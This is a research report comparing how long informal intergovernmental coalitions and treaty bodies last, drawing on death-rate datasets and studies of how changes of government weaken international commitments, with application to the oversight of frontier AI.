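# How long international arrangements for frontier AI governance last: informal coalitions and treaty bodies compared

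## What is being compared, and what it means for an arrangement to last

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies in a few countries make these systems, but people use them almost everywhere, so a government's own laws can only partly protect against their misuse or failure. Governments therefore cooperate by holding summits, comparing safety tests, giving work to the staff of existing international organizations and, more rarely, signing treaties. In this report, an "arrangement" is any standing form of such cooperation, whatever its legal basis.

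A government that wants international oversight of frontier AI can sign a declaration with a few others now, or it can negotiate a treaty, which may take years to write and more years to take effect. Elections will replace many of the leaders who sign either one, so the government would like to know which will still work afterwards.

### Three forms of arrangement

Political scientists long studied only international organizations with both a treaty and a secretariat, a permanent staff that works for the organization rather than for any one member. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argued that this left out some of the most prominent groups in world politics, including the G8 and G20. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, later compiled a dataset of 149 such groups and distinguished forms of organization by three criteria: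 who takes part, how members record what they expect of one another, and whether there is a secretariat.

An informal coalition consists of three or more states that send people with the authority to make political commitments, such as heads of government, ministers or ambassadors. They record their expectations in a declaration, a communiqué or a memorandum of understanding. They meet repeatedly, though not always on a fixed schedule, and have no secretariat. In the Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, 35 members follow a common policy on exports of missile technology without any legal duty to do so.

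States join a treaty body by ratifying a binding treaty, and a secretariat with its own budget carries on the work between meetings. NATO and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, are examples. The secretariat can act as a neutral party when members disagree. It can also develop its own aims, which is one reason governments often prefer not to create one.

A hosted body has no treaty of its own, and the staff of an existing treaty body run it. The host's control varies a good deal. The Global Forum on Migration and Development, for instance, has a small support unit in Geneva housed at the International Organization for Migration, which has no influence over the forum. Vabulas and Snidal count the forum as informal for that reason. An initiative whose host's employees also do the research and draft the standards depends on the host's budget and members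 much more than the migration forum does.

These forms lie on a spectrum, and real groups often fall between them. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering has a secretariat but no treaty. According to Roger's *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (2016), its terms of reference describe an autonomous organization whose authority "does not derive from an international treaty". The Eurogroup of euro-area finance ministers has had a treaty basis since 2009 but still has no secretariat. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had binding trade rules, but for 47 years it relied on a secretariat planned for a larger trade organization that was never created. Vabulas and Snidal class it as informal for that whole period.

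Counts of informal organizations depend on how researchers define them. Roger counted 31 in 1975 and 179 in 2005. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, count only 27 in 1990 and over 140 since. The counts probably differ because Roger includes groups with a small staff of their own and Snidal's definition does not. Both counts rise steeply, while the number of treaty bodies has grown only from 320 to 340 since 1990, by Manulak and Snidal's figures. An informal coalition can also formalize by gaining a treaty, a secretariat or both. A careful count has to distinguish this from the coalition ending, since the cooperation continues under another legal form.

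### What a treaty requires and a declaration does not

A treaty usually passes through several stages before it binds anyone, starting with signature. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signing a treaty that is subject to ratification confirms the text and shows that a state is willing to continue the treaty-making process, but the state has not yet consented to the treaty's obligations. At this stage, it is only required to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

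Ratification binds a state to a treaty it has signed. In many countries the legislature has to approve ratification first, so a government that has lost its majority may be unable to ratify a treaty it has signed. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) lists other acts with the same legal effect, including accession, by which a state joins a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed.

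A treaty enters into force on the date its obligations begin for the states that have ratified it. The treaty itself normally sets the condition, often a minimum number of ratifications, and meeting it can take years. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies these rules, opened for signature in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980, after 35 states had ratified it.

Treaties usually require a member to give notice before withdrawing, so a state that announces its departure remains a member for some months or longer. The other members can use that time to bargain or prepare, but they can do little to stop a determined government. Lipson (1991) points out in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that a signatory can always leave in practice, whether or not the treaty provides for it.

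A declaration creates no legal obligation, so it needs none of these steps to start, delay or end one. A government that no longer wants to take part can stop sending people to the meetings. The International Law Commission, the UN body that develops and codifies international law, is now working on a definition of non-binding agreements. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the provisional text from the Commission's drafting committee, which defines one as a written agreement between states, between international organizations, or between the two, that "as such" creates no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The committee deliberately avoided treaty vocabulary, preferring "participants" to "parties" and "adoption" to "conclusion".

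Non-binding agreements also face fewer domestic requirements. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, studied more than 3,000 non-binding US agreements and found that the statutes governing binding agreements had traditionally not applied to them. The executive branch did not collect them centrally or report them systematically to Congress, and recent legislation has only partly changed this.

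Legal status is an imperfect guide to behaviour, though. SALT II, the arms control treaty that President Carter agreed with the Soviet Union, shaped US policy for years even though the United States never ratified it. Ronald Reagan had attacked the treaty, but in March 1981, after he took office, his administration announced that it would not undercut it as long as the Soviets did not either. He restated the policy in June 1985, while accusing Moscow of violations.

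### Why governments choose informality

Speed is the most obvious reason to choose an informal arrangement. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it used its veto to block action by the UN Security Council. By April, sooner than any treaty could have been negotiated, an informal Ukraine Defence Contact Group was coordinating military support. *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*, by Biedermann and Stephen, lists 57 states and the European Union as members.

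Informality also helps governments keep secrets. Members of informal groups seldom have to record votes or leave a paper trail. Vabulas and Snidal cite a conference call that the G20 states held in August 2011, as financial markets fell, with no public announcement, formal agenda or published minutes. Governments that control nuclear exports also benefit from this discretion, because they may want to publish their standards but not the intelligence they need to apply them.

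Informal arrangements also preserve sovereignty, because a government that signs a declaration gives no outside body the power to judge or overrule it. This matters most when the stakes are highest. Security is the main focus of 32% of the informal groups in Vabulas and Snidal's dataset, compared with 4% of treaty bodies. China, Russia and three Central Asian states began meeting as the Shanghai Five in 1996, when border disputes made deeper commitments unlikely, and they settled several of those disputes through the group. Informal groups also cost little to run, because they have no headquarters to maintain and members take turns hosting.

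Together, these arguments form a theory that governments match the form of an arrangement to the problem. They tend to choose an informal group when the future is uncertain and decisions are urgent, because members can adjust it as they learn. They tend to choose a treaty body when the temptation to cheat is strong, because its independent staff can report credibly on who is keeping the bargain. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. The technology changes from month to month, and each government has some reason to let its own companies run ahead while others hold back. The theory therefore does not settle which form suits AI oversight.

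Roger doubts that form matches the problem as closely as the theory implies. Regional bodies that deal with the same problem, such as money laundering, differ in how formal they are, which is hard to explain if the problem dictates the form. He looks to domestic politics instead. Officials in powerful states choose informality to keep control over their own international work, and politicians choose it to get round opponents at home. His statistical analysis of organizations created between 1950 and 2005 supports this account, although he grants that the problem matters to some extent. If he is right, a leader who makes a commitment without the legislature leaves a successor free to drop it the same way, though Roger does not draw this conclusion about durability himself.

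Informality has advantages, but it makes promises less credible. Lipson describes treaties as a way for states to stake their reputation on a promise, and informal agreements as promises that are less visible and more equivocal. The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often choose soft law, because international law already has few means of enforcement and soft law weakens a promise further. Verdier, in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, identifies a more specific danger, which arises when one government sincerely wants to cooperate and its partner intends to defect. Under a treaty, the effort of negotiating and ratifying signals sincerity, because a partner who intends to defect has less reason to make that effort. Informal governance does not require it, so the sincere government may not learn its partner's intentions until the partner has exploited it.

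These motives complicate any comparison of lifespans. If governments turn to informal groups when a subject is sensitive or a treaty is unattainable, a group may be short-lived because of its subject rather than because it lacks a treaty. A long life is also hard to interpret, because members have little reason to leave a group that requires few commitments.

### Three measures of durability

Durability can mean how long an arrangement exists, how long it stays active, or how long it keeps doing the work governments founded it to do. These three periods can differ widely for the same arrangement.

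Existence is the easiest measure of lasting to count and the easiest to meet. When no clear end date is on record, Vabulas and Snidal treat an informal group as ended only after ten consecutive years without activity, and then date its end to its last meeting. A group that last met in 2020 could therefore still be counted as existing until 2030. In the meantime it is dormant, meaning that it exists on paper but no longer meets or makes progress.

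Measuring an arrangement's activity can reveal changes that are missed by checking only whether it still exists. Germany, France and Poland set up the Weimar Triangle in 1991 to help their political reconciliation. The relationship cooled after the national-conservative Law and Justice party won Poland's election in 2015, and in 2018 Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, was trying to revive it. A count of existing organizations would show no change between 2015 and 2018.

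The third measure matters most for oversight, as an invented example shows. Suppose nine governments agree in 2027 to send one another the results of safety tests on new frontier models before the developers release them. Five years later, their ministers still meet every autumn and publish a communiqué. But new leaders have taken office in the two countries whose companies build the leading models, and they have stopped sending results. The group is still active, but the other seven governments no longer receive the test results that could warn them about a dangerous model before its release. A treaty body could fail in the same way, even with a full staff and a treaty still in force.

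Whether an arrangement does its work is also the hardest of the three to measure, because the task must be stated clearly enough to check, and many declarations describe it only vaguely. Statistical studies therefore tend to measure whether an arrangement exists or is active, while evidence about whether it does its work comes mostly from individual cases.

### The claim under test

People often argue that informal coalitions end sooner than treaty bodies because they depend on the governments that founded them. On this view, oversight of frontier AI will be unstable because it is mostly informal.

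Vabulas and Snidal call informal groups "remarkably durable", even though non-binding commitments are easy to abandon and an informal group has no employees with an interest in defending it. Most informal groups are young and have had less time to fail, so a fair test has to compare groups of similar age.

The second step is about the cause: how a change of government in a sponsor country affects an arrangement. A sponsor is a government whose money, staff or leadership the arrangement could not easily replace. A change of government occurs when a head of government is replaced by someone from another party or with another base of support. This could plausibly weaken an informal coalition, which consists largely of meetings between senior politicians, because an election can replace the people who attend. The explanation would be much weaker if treaty bodies suffered as badly when a sponsor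 turned against them. It could also hold where the first step fails, if informal groups outlast their founders on paper but lose their purpose.

The last step depends on how much AI oversight is informal. *Concert Governance* (Hagebölling, 2021) notes that the G7 and G20 help to steer technology regulation. Much of the cooperation on frontier AI rests on declarations, but some takes place within existing treaty bodies and some has its own treaty. Predicting that those parts will be unstable would require a different argument, about the host organization or about how many governments ratify the treaty.

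## How long treaty bodies and informal groups have lasted since 1815

Researchers have counted how many treaty bodies and informal groups have ended since 1815, but the counts come from separate datasets that define an ending differently. The informal groups are also younger, so comparing annual death rates is fairer than comparing the total share of each type that has ended. An annual death rate is the share of arrangements existing at the start of a year that end during it.

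### Treaty bodies

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, examined 561 treaty bodies founded since 1815, each with at least three member states, and found that 216 of them, about two in five, no longer exist. In her earlier statistical analysis, which followed bodies founded by 2005 up to 2015, she counted 218 deaths, or 39%. Political scientists had long assumed that international organizations rarely die, because negotiating them takes governments a lot of effort and their staff want to keep them going.

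In the earlier analysis, the bodies that ended had lasted 23 years on average. Forty-seven of them ended within ten years of their founding, and 51% within twenty. The average excludes bodies that still operate, such as the Central Commission for Navigation of the Rhine, which dates from 1815, so it is not a life expectancy. The risk of ending is highest in a body's first three decades and levels off at around fifty years.

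An organization can end while the cooperation continues. In almost half of the endings that the analysis classifies, another organization took over at least part of the work. Successors replaced 61 of the bodies, as the United Nations replaced the League of Nations, and 40 merged with another body or became part of one. Members formally dissolved 58 others and let 48 fade away, and four expired along with their founding treaties.

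Wars and economic crises ended many treaty bodies. The rate at which treaty bodies ended rose from 3% per decade between 1900 and 1913 to 35% between 1914 and 1923. Most survived even the worst periods, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni looks for features that distinguish the survivors.

Organizations with many members tend to last longer. A trade organization with 150 members can survive losing several, while an organization with three members no longer qualifies as one if a single member leaves. Bodies that survived the First World War had on average twice as many members as those that did not. Global membership seems to help too. Over the two centuries, European regional bodies were about seven times as likely to end as global ones, and African and American regional bodies about six times as likely. However, large membership may partly be a result of success, since organizations that work well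 attract members and those that work badly lose them.

Security bodies were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as those that set standards for weights or telecommunications. Countries still need to exchange mail after a war, and abandoning a standard is expensive once their industries have adopted it. Between 1914 and 1923, 46% of non-technical bodies ended, compared with 11% of technical ones. Between 1939 and 1949, the figures were 38% and 16%. During the Great Depression, however, technical bodies ended at a slightly higher rate than the rest, 29% compared with 24%.

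In the earlier analysis, security bodies' higher risk of ending is statistically significant only if a body with a successor counts as having survived. When technical bodies end, another organization often continues their work, while security bodies tend to end because their members no longer want the cooperation. Oversight of frontier AI could involve both work that resembles technical standard-setting, such as agreeing on how to test a model, and work closer to arms control, such as agreeing on which models nobody may build. The record gives more reason to expect agreements on testing to last.

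### Informal groups and how they formalize

By 2017, 94 of the 149 informal groups that Vabulas and Snidal studied were continuing without a treaty or a secretariat, at an average age of 19 years. Another 36 had formalized, and 19, or 13%, had ended without replacement. The Zangger Committee, in which governments coordinate controls on nuclear exports, was nearly fifty years old. Groups of this age have lasted through many changes of government among their members.

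The start and end dates of informal groups are less certain than those of treaty bodies, because often no legal act marks them. The first group in the dataset is the Concert of Europe, through which the great powers managed their relations after the Napoleonic Wars. Some historians think it had ended by 1823. Vabulas and Snidal, who regard it as their most difficult case, date its end to 1856, after the Crimean War. It was definitively over by July 1914, when Germany and Austria-Hungary refused a British proposal for a conference.

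Informal groups may last because members can easily give them new tasks. The leaders who met at Rambouillet in 1975 intended to hold a single summit on the economy, but they found it useful enough to repeat, and the meetings became the G7.

Informal groups have formalized almost twice as often as they have ended. Of the 36 that formalized, 21 added a secretariat, four adopted a treaty and 11 did both. Those 11 include the Arctic Council, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the conference that became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Vabulas and Snidal know of no treaty body that became an informal group.

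Full formalization took more than 20 years on average, but much of that is due to the Inter-American System of States, which took 122 years to become the Organization of American States. If the average for all 11 groups was between 20 and 25 years, the other ten averaged between 10 and 15. Governments that begin with a declaration and hope to add a treaty and a secretariat later will probably wait a decade or more. Most will probably never formalize fully, since only 11 of the 149 groups had done so by 2017.

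### Comparing the death rates

A simple comparison of the death rates, 39% for treaty bodies and 13% for informal groups, suggests that treaty bodies die three times as often. Vabulas and Snidal make a similar comparison, using an older figure of 34% for treaty bodies, but they caution about the effect of age. The ages at which treaty bodies died allow a rough correction for this.

Of the 561 treaty bodies, 47 ended in their first ten years, equivalent to a constant death rate of about 0.9% a year. By the twentieth year, 51% of the 218 deaths had occurred, or about 111. The second decade therefore had 64 deaths among the 514 remaining bodies, or about 1.3% a year. The rate over both decades is about 1.1% a year. The second-decade figure is somewhat too low, because bodies founded after 1995 had not reached the age of twenty by 2015 and some of them will have died since.

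We have to estimate how many years the informal groups were at risk of dying. The 94 continuing groups had an average age of 19 years, for a total of 1,786 group-years. With 19 deaths, the death rate is about 1.1% a year. This is an upper limit for the recorded deaths, because it leaves out the years that the other 55 groups existed before they formalized or died. If the 36 that formalized had each been informal for 10 to 20 years, the rate would fall to between 0.8% and 0.9%.

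So the large gap in the raw shares disappears once we allow for age. But the figure for treaty bodies still includes those that merged or had a successor, whereas the 19 informal groups died without replacement. Of the 211 treaty body endings that the earlier analysis classifies, 110 had no successor. *Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) found a similar proportion in a sample of 150 treaty bodies, where 36 of 61 endings were deaths in this narrower sense. If the proportion of endings without a successor was the same at every age, treaty bodies died this way at about 0.6% a year in their first two decades.

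If we also count formalization as an ending, 55 of the 149 informal groups (37%) had ended in their original form. This is close to the 39% for treaty bodies, even though the informal groups are much younger.

| What counts as an ending | Treaty bodies, first 20 years | Informal groups |
|---|---|---|
| The arrangement ends and nothing replaces it | about 0.6% a year | 0.8% to 1.1% a year |
| The original form ends, with or without a replacement | about 1.1% a year | 2.2% to 3.1% a year |

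Informal groups have the higher rate under both definitions. The difference in the second row is large, mainly because so many groups gained a treaty or a secretariat, which is not a failure. The first row is more relevant to whether cooperation survives, and the difference there is small. It also depends on only 19 deaths, and chance alone could plausibly move a rate based on so few by 40% in either direction.

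If 1% of groups ended each year, about four in five would still exist after twenty years, and at 0.6% almost nine in ten would. These figures give little support to the common belief that informal groups are short-lived, but they do not show that informal groups outlast treaty bodies.

### What could overturn the comparison

Informal groups that ended early could be missing from the data. A treaty body leaves a founding treaty even if it fails within two years, whereas an informal group that met twice may leave only a press release. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that their search may favour groups that are well established, have many members or have an online presence. They also exclude meetings called for a single purpose, so a group that was meant to continue but met only once might not appear. If they missed 20 groups that each lasted three years, adding these would raise the ceiling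 for informal groups from 1.1% to about 2.1% a year, well above the rate for treaty bodies.

The count also misses recent deaths, because an inactive group is counted as dead only after ten years. That is about half the average age of the continuing groups, so the rule could miss many deaths. With a five-year threshold, Vabulas and Snidal find that 18% of the groups, or about 27, had died, which raises the ceiling to around 1.5%. The ten-year rule also applies to treaty bodies, but it probably misses fewer of their deaths, because most treaty bodies end through a recorded decision.

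The dataset also excludes networks of lower-level officials who deal with technical matters, such as the International Conference of Banking Supervisors. These networks might last longer, as technical treaty bodies do, or they might disappear more easily because no minister takes an interest in them. We can't tell which from the death rates above, so we should be careful about applying those rates to cooperation between technical agencies on AI.

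The record of treaty bodies also covers two world wars and the Great Depression, while most informal groups date from the 1980s or later. Even in recent decades, the death rate of treaty bodies varied widely, from 5% in the 1980s to 18% in the 1990s, when the Cold War ended. Informal groups have not yet faced a shock as severe as those of the 1940s, and one might end many of them at once.

Differences in size and subject may also make informal groups look worse than they should. Informal groups are smaller, with an average of 24 members compared with 37 for treaty bodies, and far more of them deal with security. Among treaty bodies, smaller size and a focus on security are both associated with a higher risk of ending. If the same is true of informal groups, some of them ended because of their size and subject rather than because they lacked a treaty. A proper test would follow both forms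 over the same years and compare groups of similar size and subject.

### Organizations that continue without making progress

An organization can also survive while achieving little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, used data from 1948 to 2013 on 70 international organizations that promote free trade among their members. She classed about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead. The zombies kept their offices open and usually still held meetings, but made little progress towards their goals. Her percentages seem to combine all the years she studied, so the same organization can count as alive in one year and as a zombie in another.

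Gray measured progress with a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade from the size of their economies, the distance between them and features such as a common language. She classed an organization as a zombie if it was active but its members traded less than the model predicted, and as dead if it was inactive or had disappeared from the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a standard reference work.

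This is a crude test of whether an organization does its work. Members may trade little because of a war that no trade organization could have prevented, or trade a lot because of some other agreement. The measure also leaves out success in other fields. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little in trade liberalization, but from 1990 it turned to security and built what many regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. The 38% figure therefore suggests that stagnation is common among trade organizations, but it is not an estimate for treaty bodies in general.

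Gray argues that organizations stay alive when they can attract good staff who can act without constant political interference, and her statistical tests support this. The Caribbean Community, for example, has its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana. Guyana was fairly prosperous by regional standards when the organization was founded, but it later became one of the poorest countries in the hemisphere, and Georgetown became dangerous. A report that the organization commissioned describes a secretariat that once recruited the best candidates and now struggles to fill senior posts.

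Experts can disagree about whether an organization is still active. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped holding full meetings in 1994 after Libya refused to take over its presidency. Gray reports that it met in full again in 2012. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, say that it has not met since 2007 and count it as dead, although its secretariat still operates.

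Vabulas and Snidal record whether an informal group still meets, but not whether it makes progress, so their data cannot show how many are dormant. Dormancy might be rarer among informal groups because they have no staff with jobs to protect. But an annual meeting costs so little that members may keep attending rather than announce that the group has failed.

### Secretariats and flexible rules

Debre and Dijkstra tested two rival explanations for why treaty bodies survive, using a sample of 150. One is that staff help to keep an organization alive, so bodies with larger secretariats should die less often. The other is that organizations survive when their rules are flexible enough to cope with changing circumstances. By 2014, 36 of the 150 had died, 16 had been replaced and nine had become part of another organization.

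They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which compares the bodies that die at a given age with those that survive past it. The model estimates a coefficient, β, for each feature. A body with the feature has e^β times the risk of death of an otherwise similar body without it, so a negative coefficient means a lower risk.

The risk of ending for a body with more than 50 staff was between 10% and 23% of the risk for an otherwise similar body with fewer staff, depending on which other features the model includes (coefficients of −2.32 to −1.46). The estimate is imprecise because only four of the large bodies ended. Allowing for statistical error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 80%. Three of the four ended after a major upheaval: the League of Nations after the Second World War, the Soviet bloc's economic organization with the end of the Cold War, and the Allied commission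 in the Rhineland between the world wars.

The same pattern appears in a larger set of organizations. Dijkstra and Debre found that 140 (26%) of 534 treaty bodies had died, not counting those that were replaced or merged. Only six (5%) of the 126 with at least 50 staff had died, and only one of the 49 with at least 300. They also classed organizations as major if they had a large staff, a large membership or strong powers such as a court. Ten per cent of these had died, compared with 33% of minor ones. After checking individual cases, they raised the number of dead major organizations from 16 to 21.

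Staff could cause this difference by helping members reach compromises, finding new tasks when the old ones disappear, and looking for allies when a government attacks the organization. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many people thought the International Monetary Fund had outlived its usefulness. Its staff then helped give it a new role managing international capital flows and lending to wealthy countries. When the United States announced in 2018 that it would stop funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, the agency persuaded other governments to increase their pledges.

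But governments may also give large staffs to the organizations they value most, and those organizations would probably survive anyway. Debre and Dijkstra accept that their results cannot separate these explanations. Their data could also exaggerate the effect. Exact staff numbers exist for only 100 of the 150 bodies, and most of the missing numbers are for bodies that ended. Debre and Dijkstra classed a body as small if the literature on it did not mention a sizeable staff, so a large organization that ended long ago and left few records could be counted as small.

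A very large staff does not guarantee that a treaty body will last. The International Refugee Organization, founded after the Second World War, had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949. Its members dissolved it in 1952 because they considered its task largely complete.

Flexible rules made no clear difference to how long organizations lasted. Debre and Dijkstra checked whether each founding treaty let members withdraw, allowed for amendment or expiry, described the organization's task loosely, and permitted decisions by majority vote. Across their models, a combined measure of flexibility changed the risk of death by at most slightly more than 10%, and the effect was never statistically significant. But the sample is too small to rule out a substantial effect. Within the margin of error, the true risk could be half as high or twice as high.

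When each rule is considered separately, bodies with loosely described tasks had a little over a third of the risk of death that other bodies had, but this too could be due to chance. Bodies that allowed majority voting had a high risk of death in their early years and a lower risk after about a decade. Twelve of the 60 bodies that allowed it died, at an average age of 15. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that voting coalitions may need time to settle, after which majority voting helps an organization avoid deadlock.

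These results raise doubts about the common argument that informal cooperation lasts longer because it is flexible and members can adapt it. They do not refute it, because every organization in the sample had a treaty and a secretariat, and flexibility may work differently in groups with neither. The results for staff are equally hard to extend to informal groups. They suggest that organizations with small secretariats are more likely to end, but informal groups with no secretariat do not seem to end much sooner than treaty bodies. One possible reason is that members must pay for a secretariat every year and so regularly ask whether it is worth the money, a question that members of an informal group rarely face.

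A hosted body can draw on its host's staff, but it may be less likely to survive than its host. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data leave out organizations that other organizations created. Her earlier analysis cites research by Shanks, Jacobson and Kaplan, who found that between 1981 and 1992 such offshoots died at a significantly higher rate than organizations that states had founded directly. An offshoot differs somewhat from a hosted initiative, but both depend on a parent organization that can close them without closing itself.

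## How a change of government weakens an international commitment

Death rates measure how often arrangements end, but not how many ended because a government changed. A new government can also weaken a commitment without ending it.

### From an election to a lapsed commitment

A new leader usually answers to different supporters. Leaders who take their country into an arrangement use political capital to do so, and some of their supporters, such as an industry or a faction of the ruling party, may want it to continue. *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001* (Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago, 2015) argues that these groups can keep a leader in a commitment after its benefits have faded, and that a successor with a different base of support can leave. José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero promised during Spain's 2004 election campaign to bring home the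 1,300 Spanish soldiers in Iraq, and he did so less than two months after winning. An arrangement is safer if it has supporters in both main parties, for example because legislators from both voted for it.

An arrangement can also weaken because voters and officials identify it with the previous leader. Pilster and colleagues point out that people who made a decision tend to discount signs that it is failing. A leader who reverses course also looks inconsistent. A successor, who had no part in the decision, can judge the same evidence with more detachment. Foreign allies may also be more forgiving of a leader who ends a commitment that someone else made. The association with a rival matters less if the new leader sees a benefit in keeping the arrangement, as Reagan did when he kept to SALT II.

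A government can remain a member but stop paying. International work needs money and staff every year, and a minister can cut a small programme without announcing any change in foreign policy. The cut does the most harm when one sponsor supplies most of the money or experts, since the other members cannot quickly train replacements. A treaty that fixes each member's contribution gives some protection, because a government that withholds its share is in breach. Having many donors also helps, as it did for the UN agency for Palestinian refugees.

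Some new governments keep funding an arrangement but stop sending anyone to its meetings who can make decisions. A minister sends a deputy, and a year later the deputy sends an official who may only take notes. This harms informal coalitions most, because they have no secretariat to continue the work. A military commitment can become nominal in the same way. François Hollande won France's presidential election in May 2012 and withdrew French combat troops from Afghanistan by November, about two years before the planned handover to the Afghan government. Some French troops stayed, with orders not to fight, and Pilster and colleagues treat this as defection. Working groups of career officials can continue cooperating if the new ministers allow it.

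The other members may react before the new government acts. They do not know how firmly a new leader will keep an old promise, and the leader's assurances are weak evidence because every new leader has an incentive to sound resolute. *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl, 2025) sets out this reasoning for arms sales, where a supplier becomes less certain how a buyer with a new leader will use the weapons. In an exchange of safety tests on AI models, a government that expects its partner to stop sending results has less reason to share its own or to hire people to analyse them. The exchange can then decline even if the new leader would have kept the promise. An early and costly sign of commitment, such as paying several years' contributions in advance, could prevent this. It also helps if each exchange benefits both sides at once, so that neither has to rely on promises about later years.

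Formal exit is the most visible step and often the slowest, since treaties usually require notice. A long notice period may run past the next election, after which another government can cancel the withdrawal. Requiring the legislature to approve withdrawal would be a stronger barrier. Legal form matters far more for formal exit than for quieter neglect, because a treaty does little to stop a government from sending junior officials or making its partners doubt its commitment. Formal endings are also much easier to count, and the largest datasets cover little else.

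### Two kinds of binding agreement

The United States can bind itself under international law by treaty or by executive agreement, and comparing the two allows a test of whether agreements last longer when they are harder to conclude. A treaty, in the sense of the US Constitution, needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, while an executive agreement does not. Congress authorizes most executive agreements by ordinary legislation, usually through a broad statute passed in advance. Older counts suggest that only 5% to 6% of all agreements rest on the president's authority alone.

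Scholars have disagreed about whether treaties are more reliable promises than other international agreements. The political scientist Lisa Martin argued that winning two-thirds of the Senate is so hard that mostly presidents who intend to keep the promise will attempt it. Verdier's argument that ratification signals sincerity follows the same logic. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway argued that treaties are less reliable, because many need further legislation before they take effect in US law, and Congress may not pass it. She also thought that a president could unilaterally withdraw from a treaty more easily than from an agreement that Congress had approved.

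Nyarko, in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, tested these claims on 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the State Department's annual list of agreements in force. A companion guide records each year's removals. Nyarko identified treaties by the document number they receive when they go to the Senate. Only 5% of the agreements were treaties.

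Four in five agreements were still in force when the observations stopped, so their full duration was unknown. Those that had ended lasted 7.3 years on average, but this figure leaves out the agreements still in force. Nyarko therefore used the same Cox model that Debre and Dijkstra applied to treaty bodies, in which an agreement still in force counts as having lasted at least until the observations stopped. The fullest versions of the model adjusted for the president who signed, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate.

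Treaties lasted longer in every version of the model. Nyarko illustrates the gap with a typical case, a defence agreement that the Reagan administration signed with Mexico, and gives two pairs of figures for the risk of breakdown over the whole period of about thirty years. The first pair is 40% for an executive agreement and 14% for a treaty, and the second is 50% and 15%. The second pair comes from a curve of cumulative hazard, H, which adds up the risk of ending over time, so these figures are probably not probabilities. The probability that an agreement has ended is 1 − e^(−H), which gives 39% for H = 0.5 and 14% for H = 0.15, almost exactly the first pair. With either pair, the executive agreement faces about three times the risk.

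The result held when Nyarko dropped the shortest-lived 10% of executive agreements, on the worst-case assumption that presidents had made these without Congress. Nyarko also tested Martin's explanation. If treaties last because they are hard to get approved, the gap should be widest when the president has little support in the Senate. A treaty had 27% of an executive agreement's risk of ending when support was low, and 31% when it was high (coefficients of −1.315 and −1.171). The difference is in the predicted direction but small. Nyarko calls the finding preliminary because every president in the period needed votes from the other party to pass a treaty.

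Koremenos (2019) objects in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that Nyarko left out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. The United States and Taiwan, for instance, made four food-aid agreements between 1957 and 1967, changing the goods and quantities as markets changed. Nyarko's method counts the expiry of such an agreement as a breakdown, even if a new one continues the cooperation.

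A fixed term can make serious cooperation possible. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise and stabilise coffee prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to secure their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted quotas that would let them. Both groups could accept quotas that would expire. Governments renegotiated them in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos argues that these agreements required more of the United States than the UN convention against racial discrimination, which it ratified. That convention has no end date and, in her view, requires little change in behaviour.

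The omission appears to matter. In Nyarko's random sample of international agreements, 76 involved the United States, and among these, executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a fixed term. They also dealt more often with subjects where the future was hard to predict. Planned expiry therefore probably explains part of the gap she found, but 76 agreements are too few to show how much.

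Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, questions whether treaties and executive agreements are real substitutes. If a statute already authorizes an executive agreement, the president gains little by going to the Senate and takes on more trouble. On other subjects, senators may insist on a treaty, as they did for SALT II and for a later nuclear treaty with Russia, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, although scholars often cite both as cases where the foreign partner demanded one. If senators insist mainly when an agreement is important, its importance could explain both why it became a treaty and why it lasted.

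Swaine also points out that the State Department's list doesn't show why an agreement was removed. The United States or its partner may have withdrawn, or the two may have signed a better agreement. Agreements that everyone ignores can also stay on the list for decades.

Nyarko's results bear only indirectly on informal coalitions. Both instruments create legal obligations, and a declaration on AI safety would not appear on the list. Nyarko also did not test whether agreements end after a change of president, since the model includes only the president who signed the agreement. A declaration is easier to make than either instrument, but it may not be less durable, because informal groups do not seem to end much sooner than treaty bodies.

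### What a president can end alone

The US Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote to join a treaty but does not say who may end one, and presidents have ended treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after six months' notice. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding who has the power to end a treaty.

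The texts of agreements often make leaving easy as well. Nyarko cites a count by Koremenos in which 70% of a random sample of international agreements had withdrawal provisions and 19% had escape clauses. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith, whom Nyarko also cites, argues that withdrawal provisions give a president's successors an easy and lawful way out.

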